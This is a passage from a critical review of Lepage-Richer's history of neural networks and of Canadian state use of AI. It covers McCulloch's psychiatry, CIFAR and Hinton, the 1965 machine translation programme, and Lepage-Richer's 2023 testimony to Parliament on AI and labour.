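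After a year, some patients had improved and others had not. McCulloch proposed that schizophrenia was two diseases. Patients who responded had a faulty neural system, and those who did not had a faulty metabolism, for which he recommended insulin or carbon dioxide. Later research disproved this distinction. Lepage-Richer objects that McCulloch was defining illnesses by the treatments that seemed to work on them, and the objection is sound. If the shocks had done nothing and each patient had a one-in-three chance of improving anyway, about eight of the twenty-five would have improved, and McCulloch could have divided them into the same two groups. Only a comparison with untreated patients could have ruled this out, and Lepage-Richer mentions no such patients.

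It is less clear that the neural network model was responsible. McCulloch himself made the connection when he asked for money, and the foundation that funded his clinic later funded the conferences he chaired, where cybernetics took shape. But the neurons in his 1943 model have no chemistry, so blood and urine tests could neither confirm nor refute it. Electroshock also had another source. Ladislas Meduna, McCulloch's co-author on a 1945 article about schizophrenia, had introduced convulsive treatment with drugs in 1934 because he believed that epilepsy and schizophrenia worked against each other. Psychiatrists would have given these shocks without any theory of neural nets. Still, McCulloch did use his theory to justify the trial, and that is serious.

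### Neurality and neural media

Lepage-Richer's last episode is set in Canada, where public bodies supported Hinton's research from the 1980s. He argues that officials liked the idea of a system whose intelligence lies in its connections, because an organisation built that way depends less on what any one worker knows. He groups junior civil servants with colonial subjects and psychiatric patients because, in each period, people with authority used a model of connected units to decide whose intelligence counted.

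He calls the underlying idea "neurality", the belief that all mental states can be reduced to locatable neural structures. "Neural media" spread this belief. He defines them as media that communicate "a technologized view" of human biology, psychology and social life. They present three principles as facts of nature: that wholes consist of separate units, that the units depend on one another, and that everything passes through the links between them.

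To explain how an idea about brains could have such effects, Lepage-Richer borrows from the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who called experimental systems "vehicles for materializing questions". An experimental system includes the instruments, ideas, people and institutions that researchers need to investigate a question physically. Golgi's stain, the slices of tissue and the hospital that supplied the dead are one such system, and the Illinois institute with its patients and electrodes is another. The concept gives him a good reason to treat a theory and the handling of bodies as parts of one activity.

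Rheinberger also used it to explain how researchers find things they were not looking for. His main example was a group in Boston that began with cancer research, tried to make proteins in a test tube and came upon transfer RNA. A good experimental system can surprise its users because the material does not always behave as they expect. Lepage-Richer leaves little room for such surprises when he writes that Cajal's neural networks were "not so much discovered as directly inscribed onto brain tissues". The stain blackens only some of the tissue, but it does not determine where a fibre ends. McCulloch's trial didn't go as he hoped either, and he had to invent a second disease to explain why some patients failed to improve.

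The category "neural media" is too broad. Lepage-Richer would include "smart" devices and internet networks, neither of which depends on a claim that mental states have a place in the brain. If separate, interdependent, linked units are enough, a postal service or an army would also qualify. Hinton's networks, however, fit the definition of neurality badly. Lepage-Richer quotes Hinton's aim of representing something by "a pattern of activity in many units rather than by a single active unit", which makes the thing represented harder to locate. The term "neural media" would be more useful if it excluded the internet and covered only devices and practices, such as McCulloch's trial, that claim a basis in nerve cells and that someone uses to act on the people they describe.

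### Origins and truth

A theory can have an ugly origin and still be true. Even if Cajal had proposed that nerve cells are separate only out of contempt for Cubans, Harrison's frog fibres would have grown in the same way. A theory's origin is a reason for doubt only when it suggests that people would have believed the theory whatever the evidence showed. That suspicion is fair for Cajal's remarks on intelligence, since he had no means of comparing connections, but not for his claim that the cells are separate, which others tested in several ways.

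The authors say they are asking how the computational picture became fundamental, and they largely set aside whether it is right. This seems to avoid the problem, but they don't always keep to it. The statements that neural networks were inscribed rather than discovered, and that Cajal's observations were no more accurate than Golgi's, are claims about the evidence. Lepage-Richer also concludes that the history shows the "repeated failure" of attempts to reduce complex phenomena to locatable structures, and a reader can only judge whether those attempts failed by asking whether the theories were correct.

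Even the narrower question of why anatomists accepted the neuron requires looking at the evidence. Many historians of science follow the sociologist David Bloor's 1976 rule of explaining accepted and rejected theories by the same kinds of causes, and good evidence can be one of them. A history that covers the lecture tours but not the evidence from embryos and reflexes leaves out part of what persuaded the anatomists.

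### Reviews

Robert Maddox-Harle reviewed Dhaliwal and colleagues' book for the journal *Leonardo* in July 2024 and called it "rather disappointing". He thought the title was misleading for a work of cultural history, wanted at least two more chapters on current technology, and complained about the tiny type. He also praised the writing and the "excellent scholarship", and felt that Suchman's chapter saved the book. Some of these criticisms amount to wanting a different book. He also misunderstands some of the contents, dating the wartime psychiatry to the early nineteenth century and calling Einstein a giant of the computer networks field. He accepts the argument about race without testing it.

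Other reviewers were warmer. In a review published online in *AI & Society* in 2025, Karamjit Gill called the book a "compact book of wonderfully inter-woven narratives" and a must for readers interested in how cognition became computation. A reviewer for the humanities network H-Net found that it "convincingly weaves together" the history of science, media theory and criticism of AI. In an endorsement for the book, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli described neural networks as "an almost mythological object" between idealised visions of the brain and technology that people have come to see as natural.

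## Artificial intelligence and the Canadian state, 2022 onwards

Lepage-Richer argues that governments adopt artificial intelligence largely to reorganise work, so that they can rely less on skilled staff and regain control of organisations that have become too large to supervise. He makes this argument in a 2022 article with McKelvey, his 2023 testimony to Parliament, the last part of "Neural Media" and a 2025 conference paper. His earliest case is a translation programme from 1965. His work on Canada is easier to check against records than his work on Cajal or Wiener, because governments keep files on what they buy and why.

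### Translation without translators

That year, under Prime Minister Lester Pearson, the National Research Council, a federal science agency, began work on computer-assisted translation from English into French. In the abstract of his 2025 paper, Lepage-Richer connects the programme with the Official Languages Act of 1969, which required the government to publish federal documents in both languages at the same time. This would ordinarily have meant hiring a great many translators, but the government instead paid for software that would divide the work into simple, standard tasks for secretaries and stenographers untrained in translation.

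According to openparliament.ca's record of his testimony, Lepage-Richer told the committee that one of the tools literally translated the common nouns and verbs in a text, and an operator then added determiners and revised the result. Given "The minister signed the reports", such a tool might produce "ministre signer rapport", which the operator would turn into "Le ministre a signé les rapports". He said the aim was to give the operator's work to people on a lower pay grade.

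The tool took over a step that requires much of a translator's skill. French has two verbs for "know", *savoir* for facts and *connaître* for people and places, and software that translates word by word cannot determine which one a sentence needs. An operator who can spot the mistake already has much of a translator's training. That may be why the programme failed, though Lepage-Richer's abstract gives no reason.

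Drawing on recently declassified archives, he argues that the programme was about more than saving money. Quebec separatism was growing and Indigenous peoples were forming a common front of opposition. In his account, administrators hoped that rational methods would hold the country together, and artificial intelligence seemed a way to put Pierre Trudeau's "rational" federalism into practice. However, Trudeau only became prime minister in 1968, so his federalism may help to explain why the programme continued but is a poor explanation of why it began.

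There was also a technical reason to divide the work, since no computer of 1965 could translate a government document unaided. In 1966 an American expert committee known as ALPAC found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and recommended developing aids for them. Engineers would therefore probably have proposed some division between program and person anyway. Lepage-Richer's case rests on the Canadian programme's aim of building tools for secretaries rather than for the translators ALPAC had in mind.

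Has's thesis *Le syndrome de Sisyphe dans la recherche en technologies langagières au Canada* (2013) counts TAUM-MÉTÉO and Termium among the successes that made Canada a pioneer in language technology in the 1970s. TAUM-MÉTÉO came from a Université de Montréal group that the National Research Council had funded in the 1960s, and it translated weather forecasts every day from 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so problems like "know" rarely arise. Termium is a bank of terms that translators consult. TAUM-MÉTÉO relieved translators of a notoriously dull job and Termium helped them do the rest, so the tools that lasted did not depend on replacing translators with cheaper staff.

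### Two Trudeaus

"States of Computing", an article Lepage-Richer wrote with McKelvey, appeared in the journal *Big Data & Society*. It compares Pierre Trudeau, prime minister for most of the period from 1968 to 1984, with his son Justin, prime minister from 2015 to 2025. Lepage-Richer and McKelvey argue that Pierre, influenced by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, used new communication technologies to restore central control in a decentralised state. He only partly succeeded, but he left a habit of treating government as a matter of information, which Justin drew on when he turned to big data and artificial intelligence.

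They describe the tension between the two as one between cybernetic and neoliberal government. A cybernetic government works roughly like a thermostat. The centre sets a goal, measures how far its departments are from meeting it and corrects them, so it needs a steady supply of information about its staff. A neoliberal government relies more on markets and contracts, and is more likely to treat artificial intelligence as an industry to promote. The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017 fits the second description well. Justin Trudeau's government put 125 million dollars into it, mainly for research institutes and professorships.

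The cybernetic label also suits Pierre Trudeau, who told a Liberal Party conference in 1969 that the techniques of cybernetics would transform society. McLuhan's influence on his administration is harder to establish. The two men wrote to each other for years, but a handwritten letter from Trudeau dated 25 February 1973 concerns his public image. In it, he thanks McLuhan for remarks on how English and French Canadians saw him and promises to think about them before his next public appearances. A historian would need letters or memos about the civil service to show that McLuhan changed how Trudeau ran it.

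Lepage-Richer gave the committee two examples of Pierre Trudeau's programmes, CANUNET and Telidon. He said the government put them in place to produce new data on federal employees' work, which managers could then use to set tighter limits on it. Neither is an obvious example, because monitoring employees was not its main purpose. CANUNET, a network planned in the early 1970s to link university computers, was never built. Telidon, which the government unveiled in 1978, displayed pages of text and graphics on television sets, and its promoters intended it for households and businesses. Officials may also have hoped to use such systems on their own staff.

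The comparison of father and son also leaves out the thirty-one years between their governments, when six other prime ministers held office. Other countries, including France, Britain and China, published national strategies for artificial intelligence within about a year of Canada's, so a family legacy is hardly necessary to explain why Justin Trudeau funded the technology, though it may have affected how he talked about it.

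The legal scholar Daly (2023) cites the article once, in the introduction to *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, as showing that both Trudeaus believed technology could serve the common good. He does not mention its stronger argument about control. His own survey, based on published impact assessments and on searches of departmental websites in 2021, found that technology rarely, if ever, displaced human decisions. However, he deliberately concentrated on systems that deal with the public, while Lepage-Richer's claim is mostly about what happens to staff.

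One of Daly's examples does resemble the 1965 plan. When employees stop working, their employers file a form that affects the employees' claims to unemployment benefits, and some employers add comments in their own words. The government designed a system to read these comments and predict a simple action, such as saving or ignoring them. At first it was to handle only comments that required minimal judgment from staff. This is task-splitting, but the system took over the easy comments and left the harder ones to staff.

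### Hinton and the research network

The third case in "Neural Media" falls mostly between the governments of Pierre and Justin Trudeau. In 1982 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) wanted to build up artificial intelligence research across a very large country with very little money. It appointed fellows who stayed at their own universities, freed them from their usual duties and required them to work with one another. A royal commission on the economy held the scheme up as a model, and regular federal funding followed. The commission's members also expected artificial intelligence to free Canadians from laborious office jobs for more creative work.

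Geoffrey Hinton was one of a handful of fellows who worked on approaches inspired by the brain. Lepage-Richer thinks that Hinton and CIFAR faced much the same problem of getting the most out of limited resources by connecting them well. The resources were researchers for CIFAR and simple computing units for Hinton. Lepage-Richer writes that Hinton's move to Toronto in 1986 "even coincided" with his introduction of backpropagation.

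Hinton actually moved to Canada in 1987. The 1986 paper on backpropagation gives his address as Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, his two co-authors worked in San Diego, and the US Office of Naval Research helped to pay for the work. The one-year error matters because the coincidence depends on it. Hinton and his colleagues published the method before Canada hired him, and CIFAR had settled on its structure years before they published, so neither the method nor the structure can have been modelled on the other.

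Canadian officials could still have favoured neural networks because they liked the idea of an organisation whose intelligence lies in its connections. Lepage-Richer's main evidence is a 1987 government report that recommended artificial intelligence as a source of "substitutes for [human] expertise". At the time, most readers would have taken that phrase to mean expert systems, the rule-based programs that were the main commercial hope of symbolic AI. Officials could have wanted to depend less on experienced civil servants without knowing about neural networks.

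CIFAR's own appointments don't fit the parallel well either, so it is a fairly loose analogy. Zenon Pylyshyn, the director of CIFAR's artificial intelligence programme, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor published one of the best-known attacks on connectionism in 1988. CIFAR's support for networks of researchers evidently didn't bring with it a preference for neural networks. Its fellows also differed from the "simple units" of such networks, because CIFAR chose them for their expertise and gave them more freedom than their colleagues had.

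Lepage-Richer also looks at what Hinton did with public grants, and he sees a wish to break work into smaller and more standard tasks:

- A speech recognition network of 1990 could have produced rough transcripts for human workers to polish, much as the translation tool of 1965 did.
- A 1992 project on reading handwritten digits from envelopes could have helped to sort mail.
- A system of 1998 that turned hand gestures into signals for a computer could have been used to monitor the people who wore it.

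He concedes that none of these was overtly political. The uses he describes are possibilities, and the experiments were a long way from realising them. Hinton and his colleagues tested the speech network on recordings of four similar-sounding spoken letters, B, D, E and V. The gesture system, Glove-TalkII, let a person speak through a synthesiser by moving the hands. The one person who learned to speak intelligibly with it was an accomplished pianist who took about a hundred hours to learn, so the system did not remove the need for skill.

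The Canadian post office provides a much better example. In the early 1970s it introduced machines that sorted mail by postal code, and it created a new, lower-paid grade for the workers who typed in the codes. Postal workers went on strike over that grade in 1974. In this case, the machines made a task simpler and the wage fell as a result. Lepage-Richer gives no comparable example from Hinton's projects.

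His account of how CIFAR's programme narrowed is more persuasive because it includes a mechanism. By about 1990, Pylyshyn admitted that the institute had mostly failed to build a strong applied research sector, and Hinton's work was a welcome exception. Over the next few years, CIFAR increasingly judged fellows by their partnerships with companies and public bodies. By the mid-1990s, many of the original fellows had lost their affiliation, and most of the new ones worked on neural networks. Funders who reward partnerships will get more of whatever attracts partners, whether or not an institute resembles a brain. However, the change took longer than his account suggests, since CIFAR's programme devoted to neural computation, directed by Hinton, began only in 2004.

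### Testimony to Parliament

In November 2023 Lepage-Richer presented this history to the House of Commons committee studying artificial intelligence and employment. Members had been asking how any law could keep up with such a fast-moving technology. He replied that the uses of artificial intelligence are hard to predict but that its effects on the organisation of work "remain stable". Employers tend to keep the jobs and rearrange the tasks. They spend less on expertise and training, and shift work to people in less secure positions, who have less room to use their own judgment.

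The translation programme is weak support for that claim. By his own account it was inconclusive, so it is evidence of what officials wanted in 1965 but offers little evidence of what artificial intelligence does to workers. To show stable effects, he would need figures on pay and staffing from before and after programmes that worked.

The economist David Autor, who spoke on the same panel, described almost the same change and welcomed it. According to the House of Commons transcript, he said that artificial intelligence could let people with less education do work that used to require long and costly training. He gave the example of American nurse practitioners, who now do tasks once reserved for doctors with five more years of education, partly with the help of software that detects dangerous drug combinations. A secretary who translates with a computer's help is in a similar position.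 This could be a promotion or a way to avoid paying a translator, depending on the secretary's wage and what happens to the translator. Autor wanted workers to have the power to bargain collectively over such changes, so he and Lepage-Richer agreed more about policy than about the likely effects of artificial intelligence.

Lepage-Richer asked the committee to treat artificial intelligence as a matter of labour law as well as industrial policy. He argued that official risk assessments should count its effects on job quality and the distribution of wealth, as well as the loss of salaried jobs to subcontractors. When a member asked which countries were preparing their workers best, he could not name one and talked instead about the thousands of people, many in emerging economies, who label training data "for pennies".

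He also criticised the government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for relying on companies to assess themselves, and suggested separate assessment tools for each industry. Louise Chabot, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether self-regulation was responsible. According to openparliament.ca's transcript, he welcomed the objection and said that Europe relied heavily on independent or semi-independent committees, but he doubted that a government of Canada's size could do the same. He overstated Europe's reliance on such committees, since companies assess most high-risk systems themselves under the law that the European Union adopted in 2024. The Canadian bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

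The House of Commons committee heard 21 witnesses and cited Lepage-Richer twice in its report, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies for the Canadian Labour Force* (2024). One citation is for the early history of Canadian research. The other quotes his list of effects on workers but replaces the first item with an ellipsis. The omitted item, the transfer of tasks to people in more precarious jobs, was the one most directly about pay and security.

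In the first of its eight recommendations, the committee calls for a review of whether federal labour law can protect workers as employers adopt artificial intelligence. This is close to what he asked for, though union witnesses had asked for similar things. His industry-by-industry assessment tools are not among the eight. In the sixth, the committee urges the government to use artificial intelligence to make its own operations more efficient, the ambition he had traced back to 1965.

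This testimony to the committee is his only known public statement on AI policy. He did not discuss catastrophic risks from AI in it.

### The government's systems today

In November 2025 the federal government published its first register of the artificial intelligence systems it uses or is developing. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, to make the government's work more efficient. This finding supports Lepage-Richer's view that the state treats artificial intelligence largely as a tool for organising itself, and shows how much Daly's survey left out by concentrating on public-facing systems.

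The entries give little evidence of whether these systems deskill anyone. Each lists such things as a system's users, developer, capabilities and data sources, but Das and colleagues object that the entries reveal little about the training staff need, the judgment they exercise or how they deal with uncertain results. Researchers would need those details to test Lepage-Richer's argument. Das and his co-authors can't supply them, because they studied the descriptions and did not observe anyone at work.

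Translation is the best place to look, because the government has returned to the problem of 1965 with far better technology. On 18 June 2026 it announced that it was making its own translation tool available across the public service after a pilot in seven departments and agencies, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). It gave efficiency and productivity as its reasons. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reported that, before the pilot began, some public servants were putting potentially sensitive documents through insecure free websites.

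The Logic also found that departments were sending less work to the federal translation bureau, while the translators' union complained of pressure to take on larger workloads with the help of artificial intelligence. The union has an interest in making this complaint, but it fits Lepage-Richer's prediction that employers would rearrange skilled work. The falling demand fits the prediction less well. The planners of 1965 needed a secretary to finish the machine's work. A modern system produces whole sentences, so an official in any department can get a usable draft without a translator or a secretary. If the bureau shrinks as a result, that will be closer to outright job replacement, which Lepage-Richer told the committee was not the usual pattern.

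### Computing and land

In his postdoctoral project, Lepage-Richer turns from the state's workers to its territory. According to his profile at the University of Toronto Mississauga, he studies how media infrastructure makes ecosystems and Indigenous lands "legible as resources to be extracted", and places Canadian media policy within the history of settler colonialism. His methods include archival research, fieldwork and work with communities.

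A crop-mapping system in Daly's survey shows what "legible" can mean in practice. The agriculture department combines satellite and radar images with observations on the ground, and a program assigns each field its most likely crop. Officials can then count and compare land they have never visited. Such a map does not itself take land from anyone, so to connect computing with dispossession, Lepage-Richer would have to trace particular data to a particular decision, such as a mining permit or a dam, and show that the decision would have been harder to make without the data. The profile, which predates the 2024 book, lists no publication from the project, and no later one is known.
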